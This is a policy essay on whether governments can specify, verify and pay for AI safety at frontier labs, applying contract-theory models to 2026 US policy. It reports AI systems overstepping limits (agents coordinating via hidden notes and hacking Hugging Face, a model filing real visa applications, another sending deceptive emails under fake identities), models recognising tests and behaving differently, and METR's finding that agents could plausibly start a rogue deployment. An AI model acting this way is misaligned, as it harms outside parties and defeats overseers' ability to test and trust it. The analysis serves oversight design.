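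Civil liberties groups and the libertarian Cato Institute supported Anthropic in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), and 38 employees of major AI companies also filed a brief in its support. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. But OpenAI's contract had given the Pentagon another supplier, which made it easier to do without Claude.

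Other labs may become more cautious as a result. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns of greater uncertainty for contractors. A lab that expects such treatment can avoid it by leaving restrictions out of its contracts.

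This was the heaviest pressure the American government is known to have put on a frontier lab, and officials used it to remove restrictions the developer had adopted partly for safety. The government used the law in 2026 against a company for being too cautious, but another administration might be able to use it to exclude a lab whose models were easy to steal or tamper with.

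## Can safety be specified well enough to be bought or ordered?

A government that has used money or threats to persuade a lab to cooperate still has to specify what it wants and check that it got it. South Korea could do this with exports, and Germany with synthetic rubber, because officials could count both, but nobody can count safety that way. Two economic models from the 1990s predict what a company does about the parts of a job that its customer cannot specify or measure.

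### Savings at the expense of quality

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a company to run it. Their main example was prisons. A contract can specify how many meals the inmates get, but it cannot list every situation in which a guard may use force. Like Grossman and Hart, they assumed that the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

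In their model, a manager agrees to provide a basic service at a fixed price. The manager then chooses how much effort to put into two kinds of change that the contract does not cover:

- Effort e goes into cutting costs. It saves c(e), but it also lowers the quality of the service by an amount worth b(e) to the public.
- Effort i goes into improving quality. It brings the public a benefit of β(i), after subtracting what the improvement costs to carry out.

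Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money. The government can see the savings, the harm and the improvements, but it could not prove them in court, so it cannot make its payments depend on them. At an AI lab, e might be effort spent replacing human monitors with cheaper software, and i might be effort spent inventing a better way to detect a model's hidden aims.

Society does best when c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i is as large as possible. If c′(e) means the extra saving from one more unit of effort, and likewise for b′ and β′, this happens when

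c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1.

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, and keeps the savings. To get paid for better quality, the owner has to negotiate a new price with the government, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. The owner therefore chooses

c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1.

The harm, b, does not appear in these conditions, so the owner cuts costs too far. The owner also works too little on quality because half of the benefit goes to the government.

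A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change, so the harm comes up in the negotiation. But the government can replace this manager and still use some of the manager's ideas. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the share of an idea's value that the government would lose by doing so. The two sides split only that share, and the manager chooses

(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1.

The public manager takes the harm into account but puts too little effort into everything.

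Suppose, for example, that c(e) = 4√e and β(i) = 4√i, in millions of dollars, and that λ is one half. Every dollar saved causes 75 cents of harm, so b(e) = 3√e.

| $ million, rounded | Best for society | Private owner | Public manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on cutting costs, e | 0.25 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Costs saved, c | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Harm to quality, b | 1.5 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Effort on quality, i | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
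| Quality gained, β | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Net benefit | 4.25 | 1 | 1.86 |

The private owner saves 16 times as much as the public manager, but does so much harm that the public manager produces the larger net benefit. If each dollar saved did only 25 cents of harm, the private owner's net benefit would be nearly twice the public manager's, at 5 against 2.7.

Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never does more harm than the saving is worth, although they note that the opposite case is easy to analyse. That case may be the realistic one for frontier AI, since skipping a test that costs a few million dollars could lead to a far larger loss. If each dollar saved did three dollars of harm, nobody should cut costs. The private owner would still make the same cuts as before, for a net loss of 17, while the public manager would make none and produce a gain of 1.75.

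Hart and colleagues point out that one can treat any regulation as an incomplete contract, so the result also applies to orders and to conditions on subsidies.

### Efficient production, neglected safety

Buchheim and Scherner use this theory to explain why private ownership made German war production efficient. Owners kept whatever they saved, so they had good reason to cut costs, but they could not save much by delivering bad rubber or too little of it, because the buyer would notice. Hart and colleagues make a similar argument about weapons. An army can limit the harm from cost-cutting by writing performance requirements into the contract, and private suppliers have more reason than public employees to invent something better.

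The same theory predicts that a private owner will neglect any aspect of safety that the contract does not mention. A government that bought an AI model the way an army buys a missile could specify how well the model must write code or analyse images, and would probably get a very capable model at a good price. But the contract would not protect the government against a lab that saved money on monitoring.

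The evidence from prisons is thin but fits the prediction. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators gave the difference little weight because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently.

A clearer case comes from New Jersey, where the company ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention centre with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract specified what kinds of workers ESMOR should hire, but the wording let it hire guards whose experience was in guarding warehouses. ESMOR also broke the contract's training requirements outright, and immigration officials working on the premises failed to enforce them. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

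Labs have some reasons to be careful that ESMOR did not. A prison company has one customer, while a lab has millions who can leave. Hart and colleagues say that if customers could judge quality and choose among competing suppliers, a private owner would lose sales by causing harm. But an AI lab's customers can judge the code a model writes much better than its hidden aims, and the victims of an accident may not be customers.

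OpenAI's recent safety record is mixed. On 28 September 2026 it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The next day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

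### When public ownership does no better

The numerical example favours nationalising the labs partly because it assumes that inventing better safety methods is worth fairly little. If β(i) is 8√i instead of 4√i, and each dollar saved still does 75 cents of harm, the private owner produces a net benefit of 10 and the public manager only 7.1. Safety research is a young field in which better methods could be very valuable, so this is a serious point in favour of private labs. Public ownership does better again if cost-cutting does enough harm. At three dollars of harm per dollar saved, the private owner produces a loss of 8.

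The public manager's motivation also depends on λ. If the government could not replace the manager at all, the manager would work as hard on quality as a private owner, and in the original example would produce 3.2 instead of 1.86. Leading AI researchers are hard to replace, which should help a public lab. But they can leave for a private one, which the model does not include.

Public ownership helps in the model because officials see the harm before they approve a cut, but with AI they may not see it. If neither the manager nor the official can tell that a shorter test makes an AI system more dangerous, the official has no reason to refuse it. A public lab would then be safer only because its managers have less to gain from proposing such cuts.

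The basic model assumes that officials want what is good for the public. Hart and colleagues relax this assumption and find that the case for public ownership gets stronger if officials take bribes from contractors and weaker if they hand out public jobs to supporters. A government in a hurry to beat a foreign rival might also approve risky shortcuts at a lab it owned.

### Paying for one task out of two

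A company can neglect safety even when doing so saves no money, because other work pays better. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Critics of paying teachers for test scores had argued that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not cover. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

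In the simplest version of the model, people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and don't mind how they divide it between tasks. Suppose a lab's staff will supply 10 units of effort, and the value of their work to the public is their effort on capability multiplied by their effort on safety, so either is worthless without the other. If the lab asks them to split their effort equally, the value is 5 × 5 = 25.

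Suppose the lab adds a bonus for capability, which it can measure. The staff work harder and supply 12 units, but they put all 12 into capability because every unit put into safety reduces their bonus. The value is 12 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, a fixed wage is better than any bonus, even for workers who don't mind an uncertain income.

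The two tasks usually compete less completely than this. When the employer can measure capability work exactly, the best bonus per unit is

α = B₁ − kB₂,

where B₁ is the value of another unit of capability work, B₂ is the value of another unit of safety work, and k is the amount of safety work that each unit of capability work displaces. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 12 and k is one half, the bonus should be 4. If k is 1, it should be −2, so the employer should charge for capability work instead of rewarding it.

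However, a government cannot put OpenAI on a fixed wage, and customers and investors already reward the labs heavily for capability. The government can add a reward for safety, but only for the kinds it can measure. A lab paid to pass a particular test might then move staff to that test from safety work that nobody measures.

The model supports two better approaches. The first is to make the competing task less rewarding. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers should restrict other activities most tightly when they cannot measure the work they care about. An equal delay for every lab would make rushing less rewarding, because a lab that rushed would no longer reach the market first.

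The other option is to divide the work. They find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weaker ones. A government could apply this by funding alignment research (work on making models pursue the aims their developers intend) at an institute that sells no models. The institute's researchers would lose nothing by spending a year on a problem with no commercial value, but their findings would make the labs' models safer only if the labs adopted them.

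### Which safety goals can an inspector check?

Under both models, it matters which kinds of safety a government can verify. The table lists the goals roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Safety goal | What an inspector can check | What the inspector can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Release delay | The date when the public gets the model | Use of the model inside the lab |
| Outside access | Whether testers got the models and records they asked for | Evidence they did not know about |
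| Computing power for safety research | The hours that named projects spent on the lab's chips | Capability research under a safety label |
| Security standards | Access logs, equipment, results of staged break-ins | A weakness that only a better attacker would find |
| Reporting | Whether reports arrive and match the lab's records | Incidents that nobody recorded |
| A model's actual alignment | Its behaviour in tests | Different behaviour outside tests |

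A government can order a release delay and know the same day if a lab has broken it. But a delay doesn't protect against a model that the lab is already using, and it would not have prevented a 2026 incident at OpenAI. In July, the company confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that two OpenAI researchers later traced the incident to early May. AI agents evaluating an unreleased model had struggled with their security tasks and started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. They eventually shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

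Outside access could cover that gap, if it includes internal models. In spring 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, access to their most capable models. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without any human knowing. Inspectors have more trouble telling whether a lab has shown them everything important than whether it has let them in.

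Labs keep detailed records of how they use their chips, but it is hard to agree on which uses count as safety research. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team the following year, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share. A government could make such a promise enforceable by subsidizing only the computing hours used by projects named in advance.

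Among safety requirements, security standards are the closest to the performance requirements in a weapons contract. The government can hire skilled attackers to try to steal a model's weights, and withhold payment if they succeed. If they fail, the government learns only that this team could not steal the weights in the time allowed. Still, a lab cannot easily pass such a test with paperwork, so the test is a better basis for payment than a list of procedures.

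Reporting depends on the lab knowing about a problem and being willing to write it down. A government can punish false reports it discovers, but heavy penalties for the incidents themselves would give staff a reason not to look for them. A sensible contract would therefore punish concealment much more severely than a promptly reported accident.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic

Nobody has an accepted measure of how well aligned a model is or how close it is to being dangerous. Anthropic has been fairly open with outside reviewers, so its dealings with METR in 2026 show how much a cooperative lab can prove.

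In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would commit sabotage. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It was less impressed by the alignment tests, which had missed some minor misbehaviour and which the model might have recognised as tests. It also said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence exists only after a release, so a government could not use it to decide whether to permit the release.

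In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR again accepted the conclusion but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also said that much of the other evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring, was not public.

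METR got more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR saw internal training metrics and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

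According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence from the published version that METR had found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers speed up. That explanation is plausible, but the removal leaves readers with few means of checking METR's conclusions.

The study also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told its reviewer. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company privately gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible but more reassuring than the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks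 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A government could go further than METR by demanding documents, punishing false answers, and studying commercial secrets without publishing them. But full access would not have settled the question, because Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. Most of METR's team thought progress was about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. If a lab lost its subsidy when progress reached exactly twice the old pace, the decision would rest on a judgment that the lab's lawyers would contest.

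### Models that recognise tests

Alignment is harder to check than most things governments buy, because a model may behave differently during an inspection. Suppose a model breaks its developer's rules in 10 per cent of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and follows the rules in those. It would break the rules in only 1 per cent of tests, so a government that required a rate below 2 per cent would approve it.

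Paying for better results could make this worse. If the model learned to recognise 95 per cent of tests, its measured rate would fall to 0.5 per cent, while its behaviour in real tasks stayed the same. A lab trying in good faith to lower the measured rate could accidentally train its model to recognise tests, and no one could tell from the test results alone whether the model's behaviour had improved.

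A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute shows the difficulty of specifying safety. In July 2026 it gave models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards to measure their hacking abilities. Nolan reports 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, which created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute reported in October that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but that their output more often included statements that they were being tested. The improvement is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much of it would hold outside the test.

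Inspectors can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by replaying tasks from real use, and they can examine records of what the model did when nobody was testing it. A government could reasonably require a lab to keep those records and hand them over. Verifying that a lab has done this is much easier than verifying that its model is aligned.

### What Washington asked for in 2026

The US government made four separate attempts in 2026 to get frontier labs to accept outside checks. All four were formally voluntary.

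| | What it covers | Who checks | Stated cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| May testing agreements | Government tests before and after release | The Commerce Department's testing centre | None announced |
| June executive order | Instructions to create a voluntary review before release | The NSA's director decides which models qualify | None, and no licensing |
| August framework | Review of nearly finished models for up to 30 days | Officials from several parts of the administration | Unpublished |
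| September accord | Internal controls, an outside audit, a board committee | The companies' own auditors and directors | None, but "morally binding" |

The May agreements were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government also renegotiated earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, evaluate models before and after release. One advantage is that government staff do the testing themselves. But the department did not announce what result would count as a failure, so a lab could cooperate fully, do badly in the tests, and release the model anyway.

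On 2 June President Trump ordered officials to design a review process for AI models within 60 days. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the order's statement that this would not be a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The tests that decide which models qualify may be secret.

Officials presented the resulting framework to the companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so its contents are known only from people familiar with the discussions. Nolan reports that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, and that one of these people said it had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or the risk. A developer may submit such a model for up to 30 days before release. During that time officials would hold it in a high-security environment,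 log all access, and limit use by the company's own employees.

In principle, this is the easiest of the four to verify. An inspector can confirm that a model arrived, how long it stayed and who used it. The limits on employees would also cover some of the internal use that a simple release delay misses. But officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to finished as possible, and by then a lab may have been using a model internally for months.

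The framework also seems to leave out models whose weights the developer publishes. If so, a lab could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, the one form of release that nobody can reverse. The leading American labs are unlikely to do this because they would give up some revenue, but a competitor that already publishes its weights would avoid the review without changing anything.

Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord of 29 September after a summer of hacking incidents. Basu describes it as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". According to NPR, the companies' main commitments are to have "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor to check whether those controls work, and each set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Some companies were already doing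 some of this.

These commitments, like prison standards, are mostly about procedure. Hart and colleagues found that the American Correctional Association's standards typically required a prison to have written rules on a subject without specifying their content. An auditor under the accord could likewise confirm that a lab follows its controls even if those controls are weak. The commitments described in the press also don't specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, or whether anyone outside the company will read the report. If the lab picks and pays the auditor, the auditor will have some reason to report favorably.

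Trump said the companies are "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A lab might well want to expose a competitor, but it has no right to inspect one. The board committees could matter more, because directors who have received a critical audit report cannot later claim they knew nothing, and shareholders or accident victims could use the report in court. A company that publicly promised an audit and never held one could also face a complaint for deceiving its customers.

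The government also has an unwritten penalty for labs that decline a voluntary review. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Forlini says effectively took both models off the market until the company strengthened their security. OpenAI and Google then worked with the government before their July releases. A lab that declines a review has to consider the chance that officials will impose similar controls on its next model (p in the participation condition) and the loss if they do (L), which would be large. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime.

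This threat probably makes labs more willing to submit their models, but they still do not know how safe a model must be. A lab that knew the standard could spend money on meeting it. When the standard is undefined and the penalty is unstated, a lab's best strategy may be to keep officials happy, and good relations with the White House could help with that as much as good security.

A more enforceable accord would replace "robust internal controls" with requirements an auditor can verify. It could require staged attempts to steal the weights, complete records of how the lab uses its unreleased models, and a fixed number of chip-hours for named safety projects. The government would choose the auditor, and a lab that failed the audit would lose a specific loan or power connection. These terms would not guarantee an aligned model, but they would fund work that makes a dangerous model harder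 to steal and easier to detect.

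## What would keep the government itself aimed at safety?

Officials can use subsidies, orders and threats for whatever purpose they have at the time. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic to make it drop restrictions on its models. In June the same administration used export controls to make the company strengthen its security. Making a lab easier to direct therefore makes it safer only if the government keeps wanting safety.

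### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call super intelligence. Its purpose is to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to his post, quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). He adds that the group will protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. Those goals could include safety, but there is no mention of it in the post.

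Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force and says it will weigh AI's risks while preventing overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Its members disagree about oversight. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the treasury secretary and Trump's chief of staff have encouraged some, while the Pentagon's Emil Michael is wary of anything that slows development. Scott Kupor, a vice chair who came from Silicon Valley, told Curi that everyone agrees with the president that "we need to win".

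The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027 to finish its work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules.

The task force had already dealt with one accident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic reported the incident itself. The task force then told all labs to disclose such incidents immediately and put Michael in charge of designing the reporting system.

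Michael is an awkward choice because he negotiated the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic and wrote the memo that called the company a security risk. A lab that reports an accident to him is giving evidence to a customer, who might use it against the lab in the next dispute.

### Rivalry with China

Trump changed direction on AI risk several times in 2026. On 21 May he called off a widely expected order to rein in AI (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*), but 12 days later he signed one that set up voluntary reviews. In July, after an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and attacked other systems, he said "We're looking at controls" and added that he did not want to "come in second to China" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls*).

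On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. The next day Trump blamed such warnings on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). By 9 November he had told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not put the country in "a deep second position" (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later, at a meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

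These statements are more consistent than they look. An accident or public worry makes Trump more willing to consider controls, but he accepts only those he thinks won't make the US lose ground to China. He was wrong when he told CBS that China has no such restrictions. Chinese companies have had to register public chatbots with the state since 2023, although the required tests are mostly about politics.

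Rivalry with China supports some safety goals. The national security memorandum that Trump signed in June aims to speed up military and intelligence use of AI, but it also tells agencies to guard frontier models against foreign theft (GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026)). The privacy group EPIC criticises the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). A government in a race will pay for secure model weights because theft helps its rival, and it will resist slower releases because delay does too. The dialogue on advanced AI that the United States and China set up in September shows that rivals can still cooperate on accidents. But on 24 September Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*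 (2026)).

### A share in the labs' growth

Trump already treats AI investment as a measure of economic success. In a post quoted in Raw Story's *Trump melts down over 'Black George Washington' in bizarre rant*, he called it a "Growth Engine" and said state regulation threatened to undermine it. The government owned no shares in any frontier lab when he wrote this.

Taxes give it a financial interest anyway. Under the high estimate used earlier, a six-month delay would cost a lab the size of Anthropic about $8.6 billion in profit. If the government takes 21 per cent of profits in tax, and then a shareholder's part of the rest, its own losses would be:

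| The government's claim on the lab | Its loss from a six-month delay |
|---|---|
| Tax only | $1.8 billion |
| Tax and 5% of the shares | $2.1 billion |
| Tax and 50% of the shares | $5.2 billion |

OpenAI's offer of 5 per cent would therefore add little to the conflict of interest, while the half-share proposed in Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would nearly triple it. These calculations assume that the lab has taxable profits, but a company with large past losses may not have any.

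Share prices could matter more than profits. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. If the government held 5 per cent of a company worth that much, a safety order that lowered the share price by a tenth would cost the government $6.5 billion on paper within a day. Even if the government held no stake, a president would still have to answer to voters whose pensions had fallen.

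So far the government has not behaved much like an investor. The June export controls took two of Anthropic's best models off the market, and the veto at US Steel kept an unprofitable plant open. A state also has a reason for caution that private shareholders lack, because it bears part of the losses when an AI system attacks a hospital or a power company. However, officials can see a falling share price but not an accident that a delay prevented.

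### Influence from the companies

Officials depend on the labs for much of what they know about AI, so they can come to share the labs' view of what is reasonable. In September 2025 Trump told technology executives at a dinner, "We're making it very easy for you in terms of electric capacity" (Trump 2025, *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders*). Electricity is one of the most valuable things the government could offer in exchange for safety measures. The following May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the White House was considering having a group of executives and officials design the oversight of new models.

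Clayton may go further and let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards, as Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers have had such a body for decades, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair, supervises it and must approve its rules. An AI body without a supervising agency would be much weaker.

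Kupor and other officials think auditors' reports to company boards can substitute for much government oversight, because directors who ignore them risk breaking securities law. That risk gives directors an incentive to be honest with investors. But securities law protects shareholders, so a company that endangered other people might not break it if it fully disclosed the danger to investors.

On 3 December the six companies that signed the September accord agreed to deadlines for carrying it out. They are to hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January. The controls are supposed to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs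 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the pledges are still voluntary.

There is also good evidence that the companies do not control the government. The government tried to drive Anthropic out of federal work, and Trump dismissed the call for a slowdown even though the heads of three leading labs supported it. If the companies had had more influence then, the government might have been more cautious, though a slowdown would also benefit companies that are already ahead.

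### Objections to state direction

The R Street Institute opposes both government ownership of AI companies and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. It argues that officials would choose which firms and technical approaches survive, and that firms would compete to please them. It cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry comes to "identify the interest of the public with that of the existing companies". Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares, and concluded that the only cure was to abolish the board.

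This is a strong argument against letting one agency both support the labs and restrain them, but a weaker one against safety rules. When Congress abolished Kahn's board, it left a separate agency in charge of certifying aircraft and pilots, and R Street itself accepts generally applicable regulation of AI. R Street's warning about speech is harder to answer. A government with influence over a chatbot's maker could press the company to change what the chatbot tells millions of people, and someone inspecting the model's weights would not notice.

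*Why Bernie Sanders's AI Bill Is Fascistic and Dangerous*, published in the libertarian Mises Institute's Mises Wire, makes the broader charge that the bill would give the state control of AI while preserving the appearance of private ownership. The article claims that the Nazis nationalised nearly half the economy, when in fact they sold the state's shares in the big banks and in United Steelworks. It also misdescribes the bill, which would openly transfer half of each company to the public and is closer to ordinary partial nationalisation. But the article is right that any such power belongs to the state and not to a party, so whoever wins the next election inherits it.

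On the left, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to the way Trump directs companies more than to state direction itself. In *It's Not Socialism–It's National Socialism* (2025), she argues that the government's stake in Intel serves a system in which firms owe loyalty to the president personally. She contrasts it with the 2008 bank rescues, for which Congress created a programme by law and gave instructions on how to run it. A reader replied that some of the 2008 takeovers came before that law. Anderson also overstates her case on Intel, because the government paid for its stake with money Congress had provided for chipmakers. Her description better fits the payments from Nvidia's sales in China.

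Anderson predicted that big companies would not defend the law in court, since a president can always retaliate in some other way. Anthropic did sue and partly won. No other frontier lab has had to decide whether to sue, and several accepted terms that Anthropic refused.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders call for public ownership, but only if investors abandon the labs. They would run the companies' data centres like public utilities and turn their research into national laboratories under congressional oversight. A public lab would not have to rush out a model to satisfy shareholders, but it might still have to rush to beat China. The first American national laboratories grew out of a race to build the atomic bomb. The plan would also cut researchers' pay to civil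 service levels, which would make it hard to keep the people who know how to make the models safe.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, defends state involvement on narrower grounds. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he accepts that self-regulation can be effective, but thinks safety and security also require the government. This seems right at least for security. A company cannot know which foreign agency plans to steal its weights unless someone with access to intelligence tells it, and it cannot lawfully hack back. The argument justifies help and inspection, but does not by itself justify a stake in the company or a say in what its models may be used for.

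### Does the word "fascist" fit?

Some features of current policy resemble the historical model. The June memorandum lets agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy aims, according to FedAgent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. This makes government contracts conditional on serving the state's goals, as fascist governments did with property itself.

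| Feature | Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany | United States, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on private firms | Owners kept their property while they served the state | Suppliers keep contracts while they serve the policy |
| Control without ownership | Permits, prices and rationed materials | The US Steel veto, export controls on AI models |
| Action beyond the law | The leader's will could override any statute | Payments from Nvidia and AMD on a doubtful legal basis |
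| Penalty for refusing | Seizure, or the threat of prison | Exclusion from federal work, and a threatened compulsory order |
| Courts | No protection for an owner who refused | Judges blocked part of Anthropic's exclusion and upheld part |
| Political opposition | Banned | Won both houses of Congress in November 2026 |

American AI policy resembles fascist policy mostly in its instruments, which postwar France and Japan also used. What a company or a citizen can do about those instruments is different, and that matters more, so "fascist" is a poor description of the policy as it stands. Anderson would reply that Trump is still building an authoritarian state. In that sense the word is a forecast, and the November election is evidence against it. The table does show that it is important to watch whether a president could ignore the courts, because the same contracts and vetoes would then be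 far more dangerous, even with their wording unchanged.

### Rules to bind the government

Six safeguards would help to separate lawful direction from arbitrary power. Each has a price.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost in speed or secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in a published statute | A president changes the goal overnight or hides it | Slow to pass and amend, and adversaries can read it |
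| Equal terms for all labs | Favours for friends and penalties for critics | No quick private deal with one willing lab |
| An independent judge of compliance | Officials bend the result to win a race or please a company | Time for hearings, and more people see secret evidence |
| Court review | Retaliation, and orders that go beyond the law | Delay, and some disclosure to the company's lawyers |
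| Expiry dates | Emergency powers that outlast the emergency | Repeated votes, and labs may wait for a lapse |
| No shares for the agency that sets safety terms | Reluctance to lower the value of its own holding | Loss of the early information a shareholder might get |

President Trump could cancel President Biden's reporting rule for labs on his first day in office because it rested on an executive order. Had the rule been a statute, only Congress could have repealed it. Kupor objects that fixed rules would soon be obsolete, which is a fair point about technical thresholds, but Congress could write the goals and procedures into law and let an agency update the thresholds by published rule. The agency could publish its standard and still keep individual test questions secret, as examiners do. The government now reviews the labs' models under an unpublished framework, so outsiders cannot tell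 whether officials apply it fairly.

If every lab faced the same terms, each would also lose less by complying, because its domestic competitors would have to wait too. Labs would have less to gain from friends in the White House. The rule should cover every model above a given level of capability, including those with published weights.

Independence is harder to guarantee. In 2025 Trump dismissed Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent, and the Supreme Court let the dismissals stand while the case continued. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now sits on the Super Intelligence Force. A new AI commission might be no better protected. Congress could reduce this risk by spreading the work among several bodies that no single official controls.

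Aviation offers a useful example for accident reports. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator pays for the system but does not run it, because pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that can suspend their licences. A similar arrangement for AI would take the reports away from the Pentagon. Unlike the aviation system, it would have to tell the government at once which lab had lost control of a model.

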